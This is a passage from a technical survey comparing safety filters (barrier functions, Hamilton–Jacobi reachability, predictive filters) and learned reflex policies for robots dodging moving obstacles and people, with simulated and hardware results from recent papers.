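The cone is also more cautious than it needs to be, since it forbids every velocity aimed at an obstacle, however slow the robot or distant the obstacle. Kashiri and Yazıcıoğlu (2026), in *SC3BF*, shift the tip of the cone so that the robot may approach at a rate that grows with its distance and its own speed and shrinks to zero at contact. They prove that some non-zero shift always leaves a permitted command within the limits on acceleration and steering. Then they sent a simulated car-like robot through fields of moving obstacles, with 100 random runs for each number of obstacles, and counted how often it reached its goal:

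| Barrier | 20 obstacles | 50 obstacles | 100 obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original collision cone | 22% | 6% | 0% |
| Velocity-obstacle barrier, which lets the solver choose the side on which to pass | 53% | 38% | 12% |
| Parabolic barrier, which permits slow approaches | 84% | 48% | 17% |
| Shifted cone (better of two versions) | 92% | 67% | 27% |

A run failed if the robot touched an obstacle, ran out of time or reached a state where the quadratic program had no solution. The proof that a permitted command exists covers one obstacle, but each member of a crowd adds a constraint, so the 27% does not contradict the proof. The proof also assumes continuous time, so Kashiri and Yazıcıoğlu enlarged the safety radius by 5% to cover the simulation's 50-millisecond steps.

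The theory behind the parabolic barrier assumes that the robot never goes slower than some minimum forward speed. A robot that must be guaranteed to be at rest before anybody touches it violates that assumption, and this drawback matters more here than the barrier's score.

### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

HJ reachability computes h, so the engineer does not have to guess it. Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) describe the method in *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*. The engineer supplies a model ẋ = f(x, u, d), where d is a disturbance with known limits, such as a push, a modelling error or a person's choice of direction. The engineer also supplies a function l(x), the signed distance to failure, which is positive as long as the robot hits nothing.

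The score of a trajectory is the smallest value that l takes along it. The robot picks its commands to make the score as high as possible, and the disturbance does all it can to lower it. The outcome of this game is the value function,

V(x, t) = max over u, min over d, of the smallest l between t and the end time T.

If V is positive, the robot can avoid failure under any disturbance. If V is zero or negative, some disturbances can cause a failure that no controller could prevent.

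The computer works backwards. At the end time, V is simply l. One short step Δt earlier,

V(x, t) = min { l(x), max_u min_d V(x + f(x, u, d)Δt, t + Δt) }.

In words, the value is the present margin or the best margin that the robot can secure from the next moment on, whichever is smaller. As Δt shrinks, this turns into the equation that gives the method its name, the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs variational inequality:

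min { ∂V/∂t + max_u min_d ∇V·f, l − V } = 0.

If the values stop changing as the computation runs further back, they hold for all future time.

The simplest filter lets every nominal command through while V is positive and, at the boundary, substitutes the command that raises V fastest against the worst disturbance. No filter can interfere less, but this one tends to be rough because the substituted command is usually at the limit of what the motors can do, and the filter may switch it on and off repeatedly. Borquez and colleagues therefore compute the whole set of safe commands at each state and pick the one closest to the nominal command, or start blending the two before the boundary. The result is smoother and similar to a barrier function that uses V as its h.

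The method handles the ball much better than the distance barrier does. If the ball travels in a straight line at 4 metres per second, a robot with a top speed of 1.5 metres per second can turn the relative velocity by at most 22 degrees. The collision cone's half-angle reaches 22 degrees when the ball is 0.5/0.375 = 1.33 metres away, so V is zero there. The filter would let the robot stand still until that point, then make it step aside and slightly back at full speed. The distance barrier starts to interfere at 2.5 metres and still fails. A real robot needs more than 1.33 metres because, unlike the disc, it has delay and inertia. If the designer instead assumes that the ball can turn towards the robot at will, a ball faster than the robot catches it from any distance, and V is negative everywhere over a long enough horizon.

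HJ reachability needs a lot of memory because it stores V at every point of a grid. With 100 points per dimension, a model with three dimensions, such as a position and a heading, needs 10⁶ cells, which fit easily into memory. Six dimensions need 10¹² cells, or 8 terabytes at 8 bytes each. The 36 dimensions of a quadruped's full state would need 10⁷² cells. Knoedler, So and colleagues (2025) report in *Safety on the Fly* that grid solvers are limited to fewer than five dimensions. Borquez and colleagues used a neural network instead of a grid for a simulated rocket with six dimensions. Grid-based HJ reachability can therefore protect the disc but not the legs.

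### Predictive safety filters

A predictive filter computes no safe set in advance. Each time a command arrives, it looks for a plan that begins as close to that command as possible and ends somewhere safe. In the version that Didier and Zeilinger (2024) review in *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems*, the filter chooses N future commands u₀, …, u_{N−1} to minimise the difference between u₀ and the nominal command, on these conditions:

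- The plan starts from the robot's present state, and each predicted state follows from the one before it by the model.
- Every command is within the limits of the motors.
- Every predicted state satisfies the safety constraints.
- The last state, x_N, is in a terminal set.

The terminal set is a collection of safe states in which a known controller can keep the robot indefinitely. For a quadruped, the obvious choice is standing still with all four feet on the floor, clear of any obstacle.

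The robot carries out only the first command, u₀, before the filter plans again, so the proof has to show that a new plan will exist. Suppose the filter has found a plan now. If the model is right, u₀ takes the robot to x₁ as predicted. The remaining commands u₁, …, u_{N−1} take it safely to x_N in the terminal set, and one command from the terminal controller keeps it there. These N commands form a complete plan from x₁. It may not be the best plan, but it meets every condition, so the filter's problem has a solution at the next step and, by induction, at every later step. Engineers call this property recursive feasibility. Bouraine and colleagues used the same reasoning for passive safety, with braking to rest in place of the optimised plan.

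Moving obstacles add a requirement to the proof for a fixed environment. The left-over plan is still valid only if the new obstacle forecast rules out nothing that the old one allowed. Forecasts based on a maximum speed have this property, because every position a person could occupy under the latest measurement was already inside the disc predicted earlier. Forecasts that assume constant velocity lose this property as soon as somebody turns. The terminal set must also match the intended guarantee. Standing still is enough for passive safety around people, but to avoid a ball the robot must come to rest outside the ball's path.

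Sensor noise and modelling errors can put the robot in a state from which no plan satisfies all the conditions. Engineers usually soften the safety constraints so that the solver can violate them at a penalty. Didier and Zeilinger note that the guarantees generally disappear once a violation occurs. They build on a scheme that recovers some of these guarantees. It first solves for the smallest possible violation, then picks a command that keeps to this minimum. The smallest violation behaves like a barrier function, and the robot provably returns to the safe set. The scheme requires two trajectory optimisations per step. Didier and Zeilinger's own method reduces this computation by learning an approximation and looking only one step ahead.

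Designers often leave out the terminal set. Theory often requires it to guarantee recursive feasibility, but Knoedler and colleagues observe that practitioners of model predictive control, the underlying technique, omit it with wide success. A sufficiently long horizon can take its place. In *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, Jun and Joa (2026) formulate a filter for a self-parking car without a terminal set, and their solver finds solutions that are only locally optimal. The filter had no collisions in 100 simulated parking scenarios with fixed obstacles, but this does not prove that it is safe.

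### What each method needs and promises

| | Control barrier function | HJ reachability | Predictive filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The designer supplies | A function h, and a proof that some permitted command always satisfies its condition | A model, limits on commands and limits on disturbances | A model, a forecast of the obstacles and a terminal set |
| Work in advance | Finding h, by insight or by numerical search | Solving the game on a grid, in up to about four dimensions | Designing the terminal set |
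| Work at each step | A small quadratic program | Looking up V and its gradient | Optimising a whole trajectory |
| Promise | h stays at zero or above | No failure under any permitted disturbance, from the largest set of states for which this is possible | A safe plan always exists, if the model and the forecasts hold |
| Where it usually breaks | No command satisfies the condition | The model has too many dimensions | The model is wrong, or the solver finds no plan in time |

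For a disc among a few obstacles, HJ reachability is the most attractive of the three because it finds every escape that exists. But each extra obstacle adds at least two dimensions, so even a small group of people requires more than a grid can hold. Barrier functions scale well with the number of obstacles, but the crowd experiments show a clear drawback. Predictive filters can account for sidesteps, stops and several obstacles together, but Knoedler and colleagues report that their computing time typically grows with the cube of the horizon.

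The methods also overlap. A value function from HJ reachability can serve as a barrier function, and Didier and Zeilinger point out that a predictive filter recovers the largest safe set as its horizon goes to infinity.

### When no command is permitted

The ball example failed because the barrier required more speed than the robot had. A barrier can also require too much acceleration. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) derives the condition for a drone near a single obstacle: the greatest acceleration available away from the obstacle must be at least what the barrier requires. Flying towards the obstacle too fast can violate this condition, and so can adding the obstacle to the program too late. In simulation, a fallback rule chose the command when the program had no solution, and the paper states that the safety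 guarantee does not cover those moments. It also does not prove recursive feasibility, so the program could later have no solution. *Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) shows that a permitted command exists at each point inside the safe set, but leaves to future work whether one will still exist later.

*Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (2026) gives an exact test for one barrier at a time. The test compares β, the greatest acceleration the barrier can ever require, with r, the radius of the largest circle centred on zero that fits inside the set of accelerations the robot can produce. The robot can satisfy the barrier everywhere in the safe set if and only if β is no greater than r. The robot's weakest direction limits r, so a quadruped that can accelerate sideways at 4 metres per second squared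 but brake at only 2 has an r of at most 2. If the obstacle is a person, β also includes the person's greatest acceleration, because the robot has to be able to match it. A person who can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared would leave this quadruped with no acceleration to spare for anything else the barrier requires.

Several obstacles can leave the robot without a permitted command even if its speed is unlimited. Suppose two people walk towards the disc from opposite sides at 1.5 metres per second, with the distance barrier and α = 2. Once each is within h = 0.75 metres, the filter requires the robot to retreat from both, but it cannot retreat from one without approaching the other. This is one source of the collisions that Kim counted in simulated crowds. *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (2025) derives sufficient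 conditions for several barriers to be compatible, which an engineer can check before relying on those barriers.

A more systematic remedy is to build the barrier from a manoeuvre that the robot can certainly perform. *Braking within Barriers* (2025) takes this route for vehicles with limited inputs, on the grounds that an arbitrary h may simply not be a barrier function for them. The recipe also appears in the 2019 overview by Ames and colleagues. Choose a backup policy, such as full braking. From the present state, predict what would happen if the backup policy took over now, and let h be the smallest safety margin along that predicted path. Under mild conditions this h is a valid barrier function that respects the limits, because whenever h is non-negative the backup policy's own command satisfies the barrier condition. For a point mass that heads for a wall at speed v and can decelerate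 at a, the recipe gives

h = distance − v²/(2a),

which is the stopping distance from Kim's example in another form. The result is only as good as the manoeuvre. With braking as the backup policy, the filter rejects every state from which the robot could not stop in time, including those from which it could have stepped aside.

Knoedler and colleagues run such predictions while the robot operates, and add the worst permitted disturbance. Each prediction covers only a finite time, so they prove that the barrier remains valid if the smallest margin always occurs before the prediction ends. This holds if the backup policy brings the robot to a safe rest within that time. They also found that taking the smallest margin over a list of sampled instants gives nearly the right value but can give a badly wrong gradient, even for a braking point mass. This matters because the quadratic program depends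 on the gradient. Fitting a smooth curve through the samples removes most of the error. On a real quadcopter whose model was inaccurate, the filter that allowed for disturbances outperformed the one that did not.

### Unwanted standstills

A filter that always finds a safe command may still stop the robot from getting anywhere. Ames and colleagues recall an old distinction from computer science between safety, which means bad things do not happen, and liveness, which means good things eventually do. The barrier theorem covers only safety.

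If a pillar stands exactly between the disc and its goal, and the nominal command is 1 metre per second straight at the goal, a filter with α = 2 does nothing until h = 0.5 metres. It then limits the speed to 2h, and the robot creeps up to the boundary and stops, because neither the nominal command nor the filter moves it sideways. At a round pillar, a small nudge to one side sets the robot sliding around it. At a long flat wall, the robot slides only as far as the point nearest the goal, and it returns there if somebody pushes it away.

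Control theorists call such a resting point an undesired equilibrium. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) reports in its title that these points can attract the system. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) locates all the equilibria when the program combines a barrier with a condition that pulls the system towards its goal. It also shows how to choose the program's parameter so that the undesired ones disappear or stay close to the goal. Besides standstills, *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) studies trajectories that run off without bound and limit cycles, in which the system repeats the same loop for ever. For linear systems with flat safety boundaries, *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) gives conditions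 that a designer can use to judge whether to expect such problems.

Predictive filters also stall. Jun and Joa tested filters in 100 parking scenarios, and in 50 of them a wall blocked the car's preferred side. A filter that tracked only the most likely manoeuvre and planned two seconds ahead never reached a parking space in those 50. In the episode they illustrate, it stopped near the wall. Their own filter, which weighed four manoeuvres at once, succeeded in 99 of the 100 scenarios with the same horizon.

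A stalled robot still satisfies passive safety around people, but it does not meet a requirement to step out of a ball's path. The engineer has to include that requirement in the safety condition, as the collision cone does, or in the terminal set.

### Instability in the rest of the state

A barrier condition restricts a few quantities and leaves the rest of the state to itself. In *When are safety filters safe?* (Choi, Tomlin and colleagues, 2025), the filter does everything that its theorem promises while another part of the system runs away. The simplest example has three variables:

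ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = u, ẋ₃ = 3x₁ + x₂ + ax₃.

The safety constraint is x₁ ≥ 0, and the filter uses the twice-applied condition with γ₁ = 2 and γ₂ = 3. Without the filter, a standard controller brings all three variables to rest whether a is −1 or 1. With the filter, they still come to rest when a = −1, but when a = 1, x₃ grows without limit even though x₁ stays non-negative.

The barrier condition keeps both x₁ and 2x₁ + x₂ at zero or above, so their sum, 3x₁ + x₂, can never be negative. For a = 1 this means that ẋ₃ ≥ x₃. Once x₃ is positive, it grows at least as fast as eᵗ, and no command the filter permits can reduce it. The original controller kept the system stable and never violated x₁ ≥ 0. It only lowered x₁ faster than the barrier condition allows, and the filter destabilised the system by correcting this.

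Choi and colleagues use "internal state" to mean the variables that the barrier leaves out, and they look for conditions under which it stays bounded. These are versions of the minimum-phase condition from control theory. Roughly, the internal state must have a resting point to which it returns while the barrier condition holds. In linear systems with a single input, it has to settle by itself, as x₃ does when a is negative. In other systems, the designer may be able to steer it to the resting point.

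In an example with a pole balanced on a cart, the barrier kept the pole within 60 degrees of upright, but the cart drifted away under the plain filter. A controller designed to stabilise the cart as well still let it drift when the filter allowed h to fall only slowly (γ₁ = γ₂ = 2), but stabilised it when h could fall faster (γ₁ = γ₂ = 10). In a variant with a second motor at the pole's hinge, the plain filter held the pole back by pushing the cart, which built up momentum. Adding a stability condition to the quadratic program kept the cart in place and the pole within its limit.

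Choi and colleagues did not test a legged robot, but the warning is quite relevant to one. If a filter acts on a quadruped's joint torques and uses the distance from the trunk to an obstacle as its barrier, the torques first appear in the second derivative of that distance. The internal state then has 34 of the 36 dimensions by the paper's count, including everything that determines whether the robot stays upright. A stability condition like the one for the cart could in principle protect the robot's balance. But the analysis assumes unlimited inputs, and Choi and colleagues expect real limits to make the internal state harder to stabilise.

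## Training a policy to avoid collisions

A network trained on the full simulated robot can use all 12 joints to dodge, unlike a filter that models the robot as a disc. The training reward can also penalise falls as well as collisions. But training only raises an average score over simulated encounters, and safety influences training only through its effect on that score.

### REBot's three stages

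REBot, the reflex system that Xu and colleagues built for the Go2, switches between three stages:

- **Normal.** The robot does its ordinary work. In the experiments it stood still, held up by a PD controller.
- **Avoidance.** This stage starts when an obstacle moves towards the robot, that is, when v_o·(p − p_o) > 0, where p is the robot's position, p_o the obstacle's and v_o the obstacle's velocity. A neural network then sets the 12 joint targets.
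- **Recovery.** If the body tilts too far, the joints move too fast or the trunk sinks too low, a second network takes over and brings the robot back to a stable stance. Each of the three conditions has a fixed threshold.

The rule that starts the avoidance stage does not take distance or time into account, so it applies even to a ball that will pass 3 metres to one side or a person strolling towards the robot from the far end of a hall. This hardly matters in a laboratory, where every obstacle is aimed at the robot, but in a busy corridor the robot would dodge constantly.

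The avoidance network receives the position, velocity and radius of a single obstacle, along with the robot's own motion, joint torques and foot forces. It has no input for walls or bystanders, so it cannot account for a person standing where the robot is about to jump. In tests on the real robot, a motion capture system supplied the obstacle's position, using cameras around the room to track reflective markers on the robot and the obstacle to within a millimetre. The tests therefore did not require the robot to find the obstacle with its own sensors.

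### The reward and the curriculum

Two terms of the reward concern the obstacle directly:

r_distance = −exp(−(d − r)),

r_collision = +1 without contact, −1 with contact.

Here d is the distance from the obstacle's centre to a box around the robot and r is the obstacle's radius, so d − r is the gap between them in metres. Under the distance term, the policy loses 1 point at contact, 0.37 at a gap of 1 metre and 0.14 at 2 metres. The collision term makes each time step in contact 2 points worse than a step without contact. The policy therefore loses fewer points for a brief graze than for a long push, although both count as failures in the avoidance success rate.

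Other terms reward diagonal leg pairs landing together, as in a trot, and penalise energy use and sudden changes in foot force. Three "adaptive" terms encourage the policy to vary its actions, to move faster when the reaction time is short, and to move away from the obstacle. The last of these is −v·(p_o − p), where v is the robot's velocity. At a given speed, it is largest when the robot moves directly away from the obstacle and zero when it moves purely sideways, even though moving directly away fails against a ball faster than the robot. The collision term has to compensate for this. The trained robot mostly jumps away from obstacles in front or to the side, and crouches under those that come from above.

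Xu and colleagues trained the avoidance policy in two phases. In the first, a stationary obstacle appeared near the robot after a delay, and the robot had to be clear of that spot in time. In the second, the obstacle flew at the robot from a random direction. Obstacle speeds ranged from 1 to 6 metres per second, radii from 5 to 30 cm, and the friction factor from 0.5 to 1.25. The dodge in the corridor requirement involves a sideways acceleration of 4 metres per second squared, which needs a friction coefficient of about 0.41, so training never included a floor too slippery for it.

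### Success by reaction time

In simulation, the share of trials without a collision depended heavily on the reaction time:

| Reaction time | REBot | Agile But Safe | Reactive RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–0.5 s | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5–1.5 s | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 1.5–4.0 s | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

The top row is consistent with the ball example, in which a half-metre sidestep took 0.6 seconds including the delay. However, the baselines are weak, because Agile But Safe is a controller for running fast among fixed obstacles and the other method was developed for drones.

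The robot has to avoid the obstacle and end up standing. Xu and colleagues define the recovery rate as a share of the successful dodges, and report 0.59 for the middle range of reaction times. The robot dodged successfully in 65% of the trials in that range, so if the definition is taken literally, it ended up both untouched and stable in only 38% of them (0.65 × 0.59).

They also removed parts of the system one at a time. Without the recovery network, avoidance in the middle range hardly changed (0.63), but the recovery rate dropped to 0.31. Without the adaptive rewards, avoidance fell to 0.59 and the policy converged on one manoeuvre, such as jumping backwards, whatever the obstacle did. Skipping the first phase of training reduced avoidance the most, from 0.65 to 0.48 in the results table, although the paper's text gives the decline as 5%.

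The Go2 avoided obstacles coming from the front more easily than those coming from behind, because its legs are better at jumping backwards than forwards. The policy's overall success rate therefore depends on how many obstacles come from each direction.

On the physical Go2, experimenters poked at the robot with a stick, threw balls at it and kicked at it. It avoided 56% of these attacks, with a recovery rate of 53%. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop from simulation mainly to control delays, varying floor friction and motor behaviour that the simulator did not model. They do not say how many trials they ran, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error for the 56%.

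### Reflexes on wheels

*Unleashing the Agility of Wheeled-Legged Robots for High-Dynamic Reflexive Obstacle Evasion* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to the M20, a robot with wheels on its legs. Its system, AWARE, starts to evade only when an obstacle is within 3 metres and its speed relative to the robot exceeds 0.5 metres per second. For a ball at 4 metres per second, that leaves the robot 0.75 seconds to evade. In training, the policy was penalised for dodging obstacles that stood still or were going to miss, which deals with the false alarms that REBot's rule would cause.

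In AWARE, an upper network chooses a velocity and one of two lower networks to carry it out. One lower network learned gentle movements, with accelerations of up to 1.5 m/s², and the other learned violent ones, with accelerations of up to 5.5 m/s² forwards and 3 m/s² sideways. In simulation, AWARE avoided the obstacle in 29% of trials with a reaction time of up to 1 second, 93% of those with 1 to 2 seconds, and 97% of those with 2 to 3 seconds.

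The physical M20, again using motion capture, succeeded in 71% of 75 trials. The failures came from motors reaching their limits, delays in tracking and communication, and differences between the simulated and real robot. The M20 moved an average of 1.2 metres per dodge, more than the one metre of free floor in the corridor requirement.

Zhao and colleagues also measured the simulated robot's acceleration as it started moving. It averaged 4.13 metres per second squared when the robot started by rolling but only 2.78 when it started by stepping, which is how it dodges sideways. At the lower acceleration, a half-metre sidestep takes 0.6 seconds, so the robot in the corridor would have to detect the ball at 2.8 metres instead of the 2.4 metres assumed in the requirement.

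### Avoidance from raw lidar

*Omni-Perception* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) does not use motion capture. Its policy for the Go2 takes the last ten lidar scans, the robot's own motion and a velocity command, and outputs joint targets directly. Separate parts of the network process near and distant points.

One way to teach avoidance is to change the target velocity in the reward. The method divides the robot's surroundings into 36 sectors. Each sector with an obstacle closer than a threshold, for example 1 metre, adds a velocity that points away from the obstacle and grows as the gap shrinks. The reward is highest when the robot moves at the commanded velocity plus the sum of these added velocities. A second term rewards the robot for keeping long, clear lines of sight.

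The added velocity depends on the obstacle's position but not its speed, so a wall and a ball at the same distance have the same effect. With a threshold of 1 metre, a ball approaching at 4 metres per second is 0.25 seconds from impact when this term first takes effect. The policy may learn from the other terms to start moving earlier, since successive scans show the ball's motion.

On the real robot, Wang and colleagues ran 30 trials of each type against Unitree's built-in system:

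| Obstacle | Omni-Perception | Unitree's system |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 30/30 | 30/30 |
| Moving people | 27/30 | 0/30 |
| Aerial | 21/30 | 0/30 |
| Small | 25/30 | 30/30 |

The policy did worse on small objects because it averages distant points, which can erase a thin rod. It also treated tall grass as a dangerous obstacle.

The definition of success needs checking, because a success rate can include runs with collisions. In one simulated test, the robot had to cross an area of 12 by 4 metres among six obstacles moving at 1.5 metres per second, and success meant reaching the far end. It succeeded in 76.7% of 30 runs and had a collision rate of 56.7%. If these are 23 successful runs and 17 with a collision, the robot hit something in at least ten of the successful runs.

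### The price of a collision

More training would raise some of these rates, but even a perfect training algorithm would not remove the collisions. Suppose a robot gains 1 point by squeezing past a person and loses 100 points if it hits them. If the probability of a collision is p, squeezing past is worth

1 − 100p

on average, which is positive whenever p is below 1%. The best policy under this reward therefore takes every risk below 1%. At a risk of 0.5%, it gains 5,000 points over 10,000 encounters and hits 50 people. The algorithm has done exactly what the designer asked for.

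Discounting makes the policy take more risks. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 50 decisions per second, a penalty of 100 received three seconds from now counts as only 22, so the acceptable risk rises to about 4.5%.

The published rewards also trade collision avoidance against velocity tracking. AWARE's policy receives 5 points for a successful evasion and loses 10 for a failure, so raising the risk of failure by one percentage point lowers its expected reward by 0.15 points. It also loses half the square of its tracking error at every step. Ignoring discounting, one step with an error of 0.55 metres per second lowers the reward by the same amount. In Omni-Perception, the penalty for contact is 0.02 times the square of the force. A 5-newton contact therefore loses the policy 0.5 points, a quarter of the maximum reward per step for moving at the right velocity.

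Raising the penalty to 10,000 points lowers the acceptable risk in the first example to 0.01%, but the policy then has few collisions to learn from in training. A very large penalty may also make standing still the best choice, which would not protect the robot from an incoming ball. In *BARE*, a paper on a reflex system for humanoids, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) state that trade-offs between rewards provide no formal guarantee of either avoidance or stability.

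### Limits on average cost

Constrained reinforcement learning replaces the fixed price with a limit. The algorithm looks for the policy that solves

maximise E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ cₜ] ≤ D,

where E is the average over episodes, rₜ the reward and cₜ the cost at step t. If the cost is 1 for a collision, which ends the episode, and 0 otherwise, then D is the highest permitted share of episodes with a collision. Many algorithms of this type, such as PPO-Lagrangian, still use a penalty but adjust it during training. They raise it while collisions exceed the limit and lower it when they don't. The designer can then state an acceptable collision rate and need not guess a price.

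The limit applies to the average failure rate, though. Suppose one encounter in ten involves a ball from behind, and the robot fails in 10% of these and never in the others. Its average failure rate is 1%, so it meets a limit of 1%. Anyone who always approaches from behind faces a risk ten times as high. If the robot moves to a building where half the balls come from behind, the average rises to 5% even though the policy is the same.

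Setting D to zero does not help if training includes encounters that no policy can survive, as REBot's does with reaction times as short as 0.1 seconds. Whatever the value of D, the algorithm estimates the cost from a finite number of simulated episodes. The constraint also does not apply to individual states, whereas a valid barrier function restricts the command at every state.

### Training with a filter and then removing it

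A policy might learn to satisfy the barrier condition by itself if a filter corrected it during training. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, test this idea. At each training step, the policy proposes a velocity, the filter shifts it to the nearest one that satisfies ∇h·v ≥ −αh, and the simulated robot carries out the corrected velocity. The policy also receives an extra reward,

min(∇h·v + αh, 0) + exp(−|v − v_safe|²/σ²) − 1,

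where v is the proposed velocity, v_safe the corrected one and σ a constant that sets how quickly the penalty grows. The first part is negative when the proposal violates the barrier condition, by the amount of the violation. The rest is zero when the filter changes nothing and approaches −1 as the correction grows.

They compared four ways of training in a simple task, in which a point on a plane had to reach a goal without touching fixed obstacles or walls. Each success rate comes from 1,000 random layouts:

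| Training | Filter on in the test | No filter in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and barrier reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Barrier reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

With the filter removed, the policy trained with only a filter did worse than a policy trained without one. The filter had prevented the policy's mistakes, so nothing in training taught it to avoid them. If such a filter fails or an engineer switches it off, the robot may be more dangerous than one trained without a filter.

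The barrier reward largely solves this problem. A policy trained on the reward alone succeeded in 91.9% of layouts, almost as many as a policy trained with both the reward and the filter but tested without the filter. The training filter seems to have mattered more when random disturbances affected the point's velocity. Under those conditions, the policy trained with both succeeded in 91.7% of layouts without a filter, compared with 87.6% for the policy trained on the barrier reward alone. Yang and colleagues also note that penalties used alone are often sensitive to their weights, and that the filter keeps the robot safe during training.

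Even for the best policy, removing the filter raised the failure rate from 1.0 to 7.3%. It also removed the theorem. Yang and colleagues prove that a filter designed for continuous time still works in a simulator with time steps of length Δt, up to a small error:

h after k steps ≥ (1 − αΔt)ᵏ h₀ − μ/(αΔt),

where h₀ is the starting value of h and μ bounds the error that one step can introduce. The last term shrinks to zero as the steps get shorter. But the proof assumes that the robot carries out safe velocities, and without the filter nothing ensures this. What remains is a measured success rate.

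Yang and colleagues remove the filter because real sensors give noisy estimates of the state, and a policy can learn in training to allow for the noise. They trained a Unitree G1 humanoid in this way and ran it without a filter. The robot located obstacles with a camera, treated them as cylinders and steered round them even when its velocity command led straight into them. It also climbed 30 cm steps, on which a policy trained without the barrier terms stumbled. These demonstrations used stationary obstacles, so they do not show how often the robot would avoid a moving person.

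*PAC-MAN* (Yang, Li and Ames, 2026) extended the approach to thrown balls. The G1 saw each ball only through a head-mounted depth camera and dodged 95% of real throws. The paper also shows that the benefit of training with a barrier depends on what the robot can see. One version, which performed best with accurate ball positions, got worse with a fixed camera. It recovered when the camera could turn to follow the ball, or when a filter with access to the true ball state ran alongside the policy.

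### Shaping a biped's footsteps

Reward shaping and command filtering can be combined. Paredes and Hereid (2026), in *Model-Informed Safe Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion via Step-to-Step Prediction*, measured each separately and both together. Their policy sets where a simulated Digit humanoid puts its next foot. A biped pushed sideways may cross its legs and trip over itself, so in their main test they require at least 8 cm between the feet from side to side.

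A pendulum model predicts the robot's state at the next footfall for any foot placement. If B is the margin by which the prediction satisfies a safety limit, the condition is

B at the next step ≥ (1 − γ) × B now,

with a constant γ between 0 and 1. This is the barrier condition applied once per footstep. During training, the policy loses reward for any placement that breaks the condition. During operation, a filter can move the foot to the nearest placement that meets it. For a fixed step duration this takes only a few comparisons.

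In the test, Digit walked at up to 1.2 metres per second while forces of 300 newtons forwards and 300 newtons sideways pushed it for 0.4 seconds at a time. Paredes and Hereid added up how far the feet came inside the 8 cm limit at each footfall and divided by the total for the worst policy:

| | Filter off | Filter on |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 1.0 | 0.23 |
| Reward with safety shaping | 0.13 | no measured violations |

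The filter alone did not prevent every violation because the controller beneath it did not place the feet exactly where the filter commanded. This tracking error can cause violations even though the filter's condition holds in the pendulum model. The shaped policy chose wider steps, which left room for the error. Adding the filter to the shaped policy made the robot's sideways speed oscillate more and take longer to settle.

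These numbers come from one simulated trial and concern the robot's own legs, not obstacles. Paredes and Hereid say the numbers are not guarantees for the full robot. The combination of policy and filter is still promising for avoidance, because a policy that stays well away from the limit rarely needs the filter and is less affected by the filter's errors.

### What a learned reflex adds

A filter that models the robot as a disc can come with a proof of safety, which learned policies lack, but it cannot account for ducking. When a ball comes in at head height, a robot can lower its body by 20 cm in about 0.2 seconds by letting itself drop, whereas the half-metre sidestep takes 0.5 seconds. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, ducking could avoid a ball that is only 1.2 metres away and moving at 4 metres per second. The disc-based filter would find no safe command in that case.

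Humanoids have even more options. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Dodgeball*, argue that a humanoid cannot escape fast objects just by changing its velocity, and has to coordinate its whole body and its footsteps. Their reward works out, for each of ten body parts, the acceleration needed to get clear,

a = 2δ/τ²,

where δ is the distance that the part still has to move and τ the time until the obstacle is closest. This is the formula behind the sidestep calculation, applied to a head or a shin. If a part must move 0.5 metres in 0.5 seconds, the reward treats the threat to it as almost the maximum. With a full second left, the threat is about a fifth of the maximum. Once the danger has passed, another term rewards the robot for bringing its capture point back between its feet.

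Li and colleagues designed BARE to make a G1 humanoid dodge with small movements, such as raising an arm or lifting a leg. It estimates the risk to each part of the robot's body, picks a suitable motion from a library of recorded human dodges, and adjusts the motion's speed to the threat. A trained network corrects the joint angles. In simulation, BARE avoided 12% of obstacles with less than 0.5 seconds to impact, 53% of those with 0.5 to 1.5 seconds and 83% of those with 1.5 to 3 seconds. A version of REBot adapted to the same humanoid avoided 10%, 39% and 64%. In successful trials, BARE shifted the robot's base by about 15 cm, compared with 75 cm or more for REBot, so it could dodge in places where a jump would hit a wall or a bystander. On the real robot, BARE succeeded in 57% of trials.

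The network also responds faster than an optimiser. REBot's avoidance policy has three hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 units, so each decision takes roughly 200,000 multiplications. This is a trivial load for an onboard computer, and it is the same every time. An optimiser may need longer in a difficult situation, when time is short. The predictive controller that Zhao and colleagues used as a baseline planned 20 times a second, so a ball moving at 4 metres per second would travel 20 cm between plans.

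However, neither whole-body movement nor low latency has helped much when the robot has very little time to react. With less than half a second, REBot avoided 5% of obstacles and BARE 12%, and both were given the obstacle's position. Other systems try to estimate that position with onboard sensors. *APREBot* (2025) combines lidar with a camera that follows the obstacle, and *Learning Agile Humanoid Dodgeball with Onboard Monocular Vision* (2026) trains its policy on true ball positions, then switches to estimates from a single camera. *UEREBot* (2026) adds a planner so that a quadruped can dodge while walking to a goal over rough ground.

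## Placing a filter over a learned walking controller

In a common design, a safety filter corrects the velocity command or the planned foothold, and a learned policy moves the legs to carry out the result. The policy needs no retraining when the safety condition changes, but the robot is safe only if the policy follows the corrected command closely enough and the filter has accurate obstacle positions.

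### From a safe command to a safe robot

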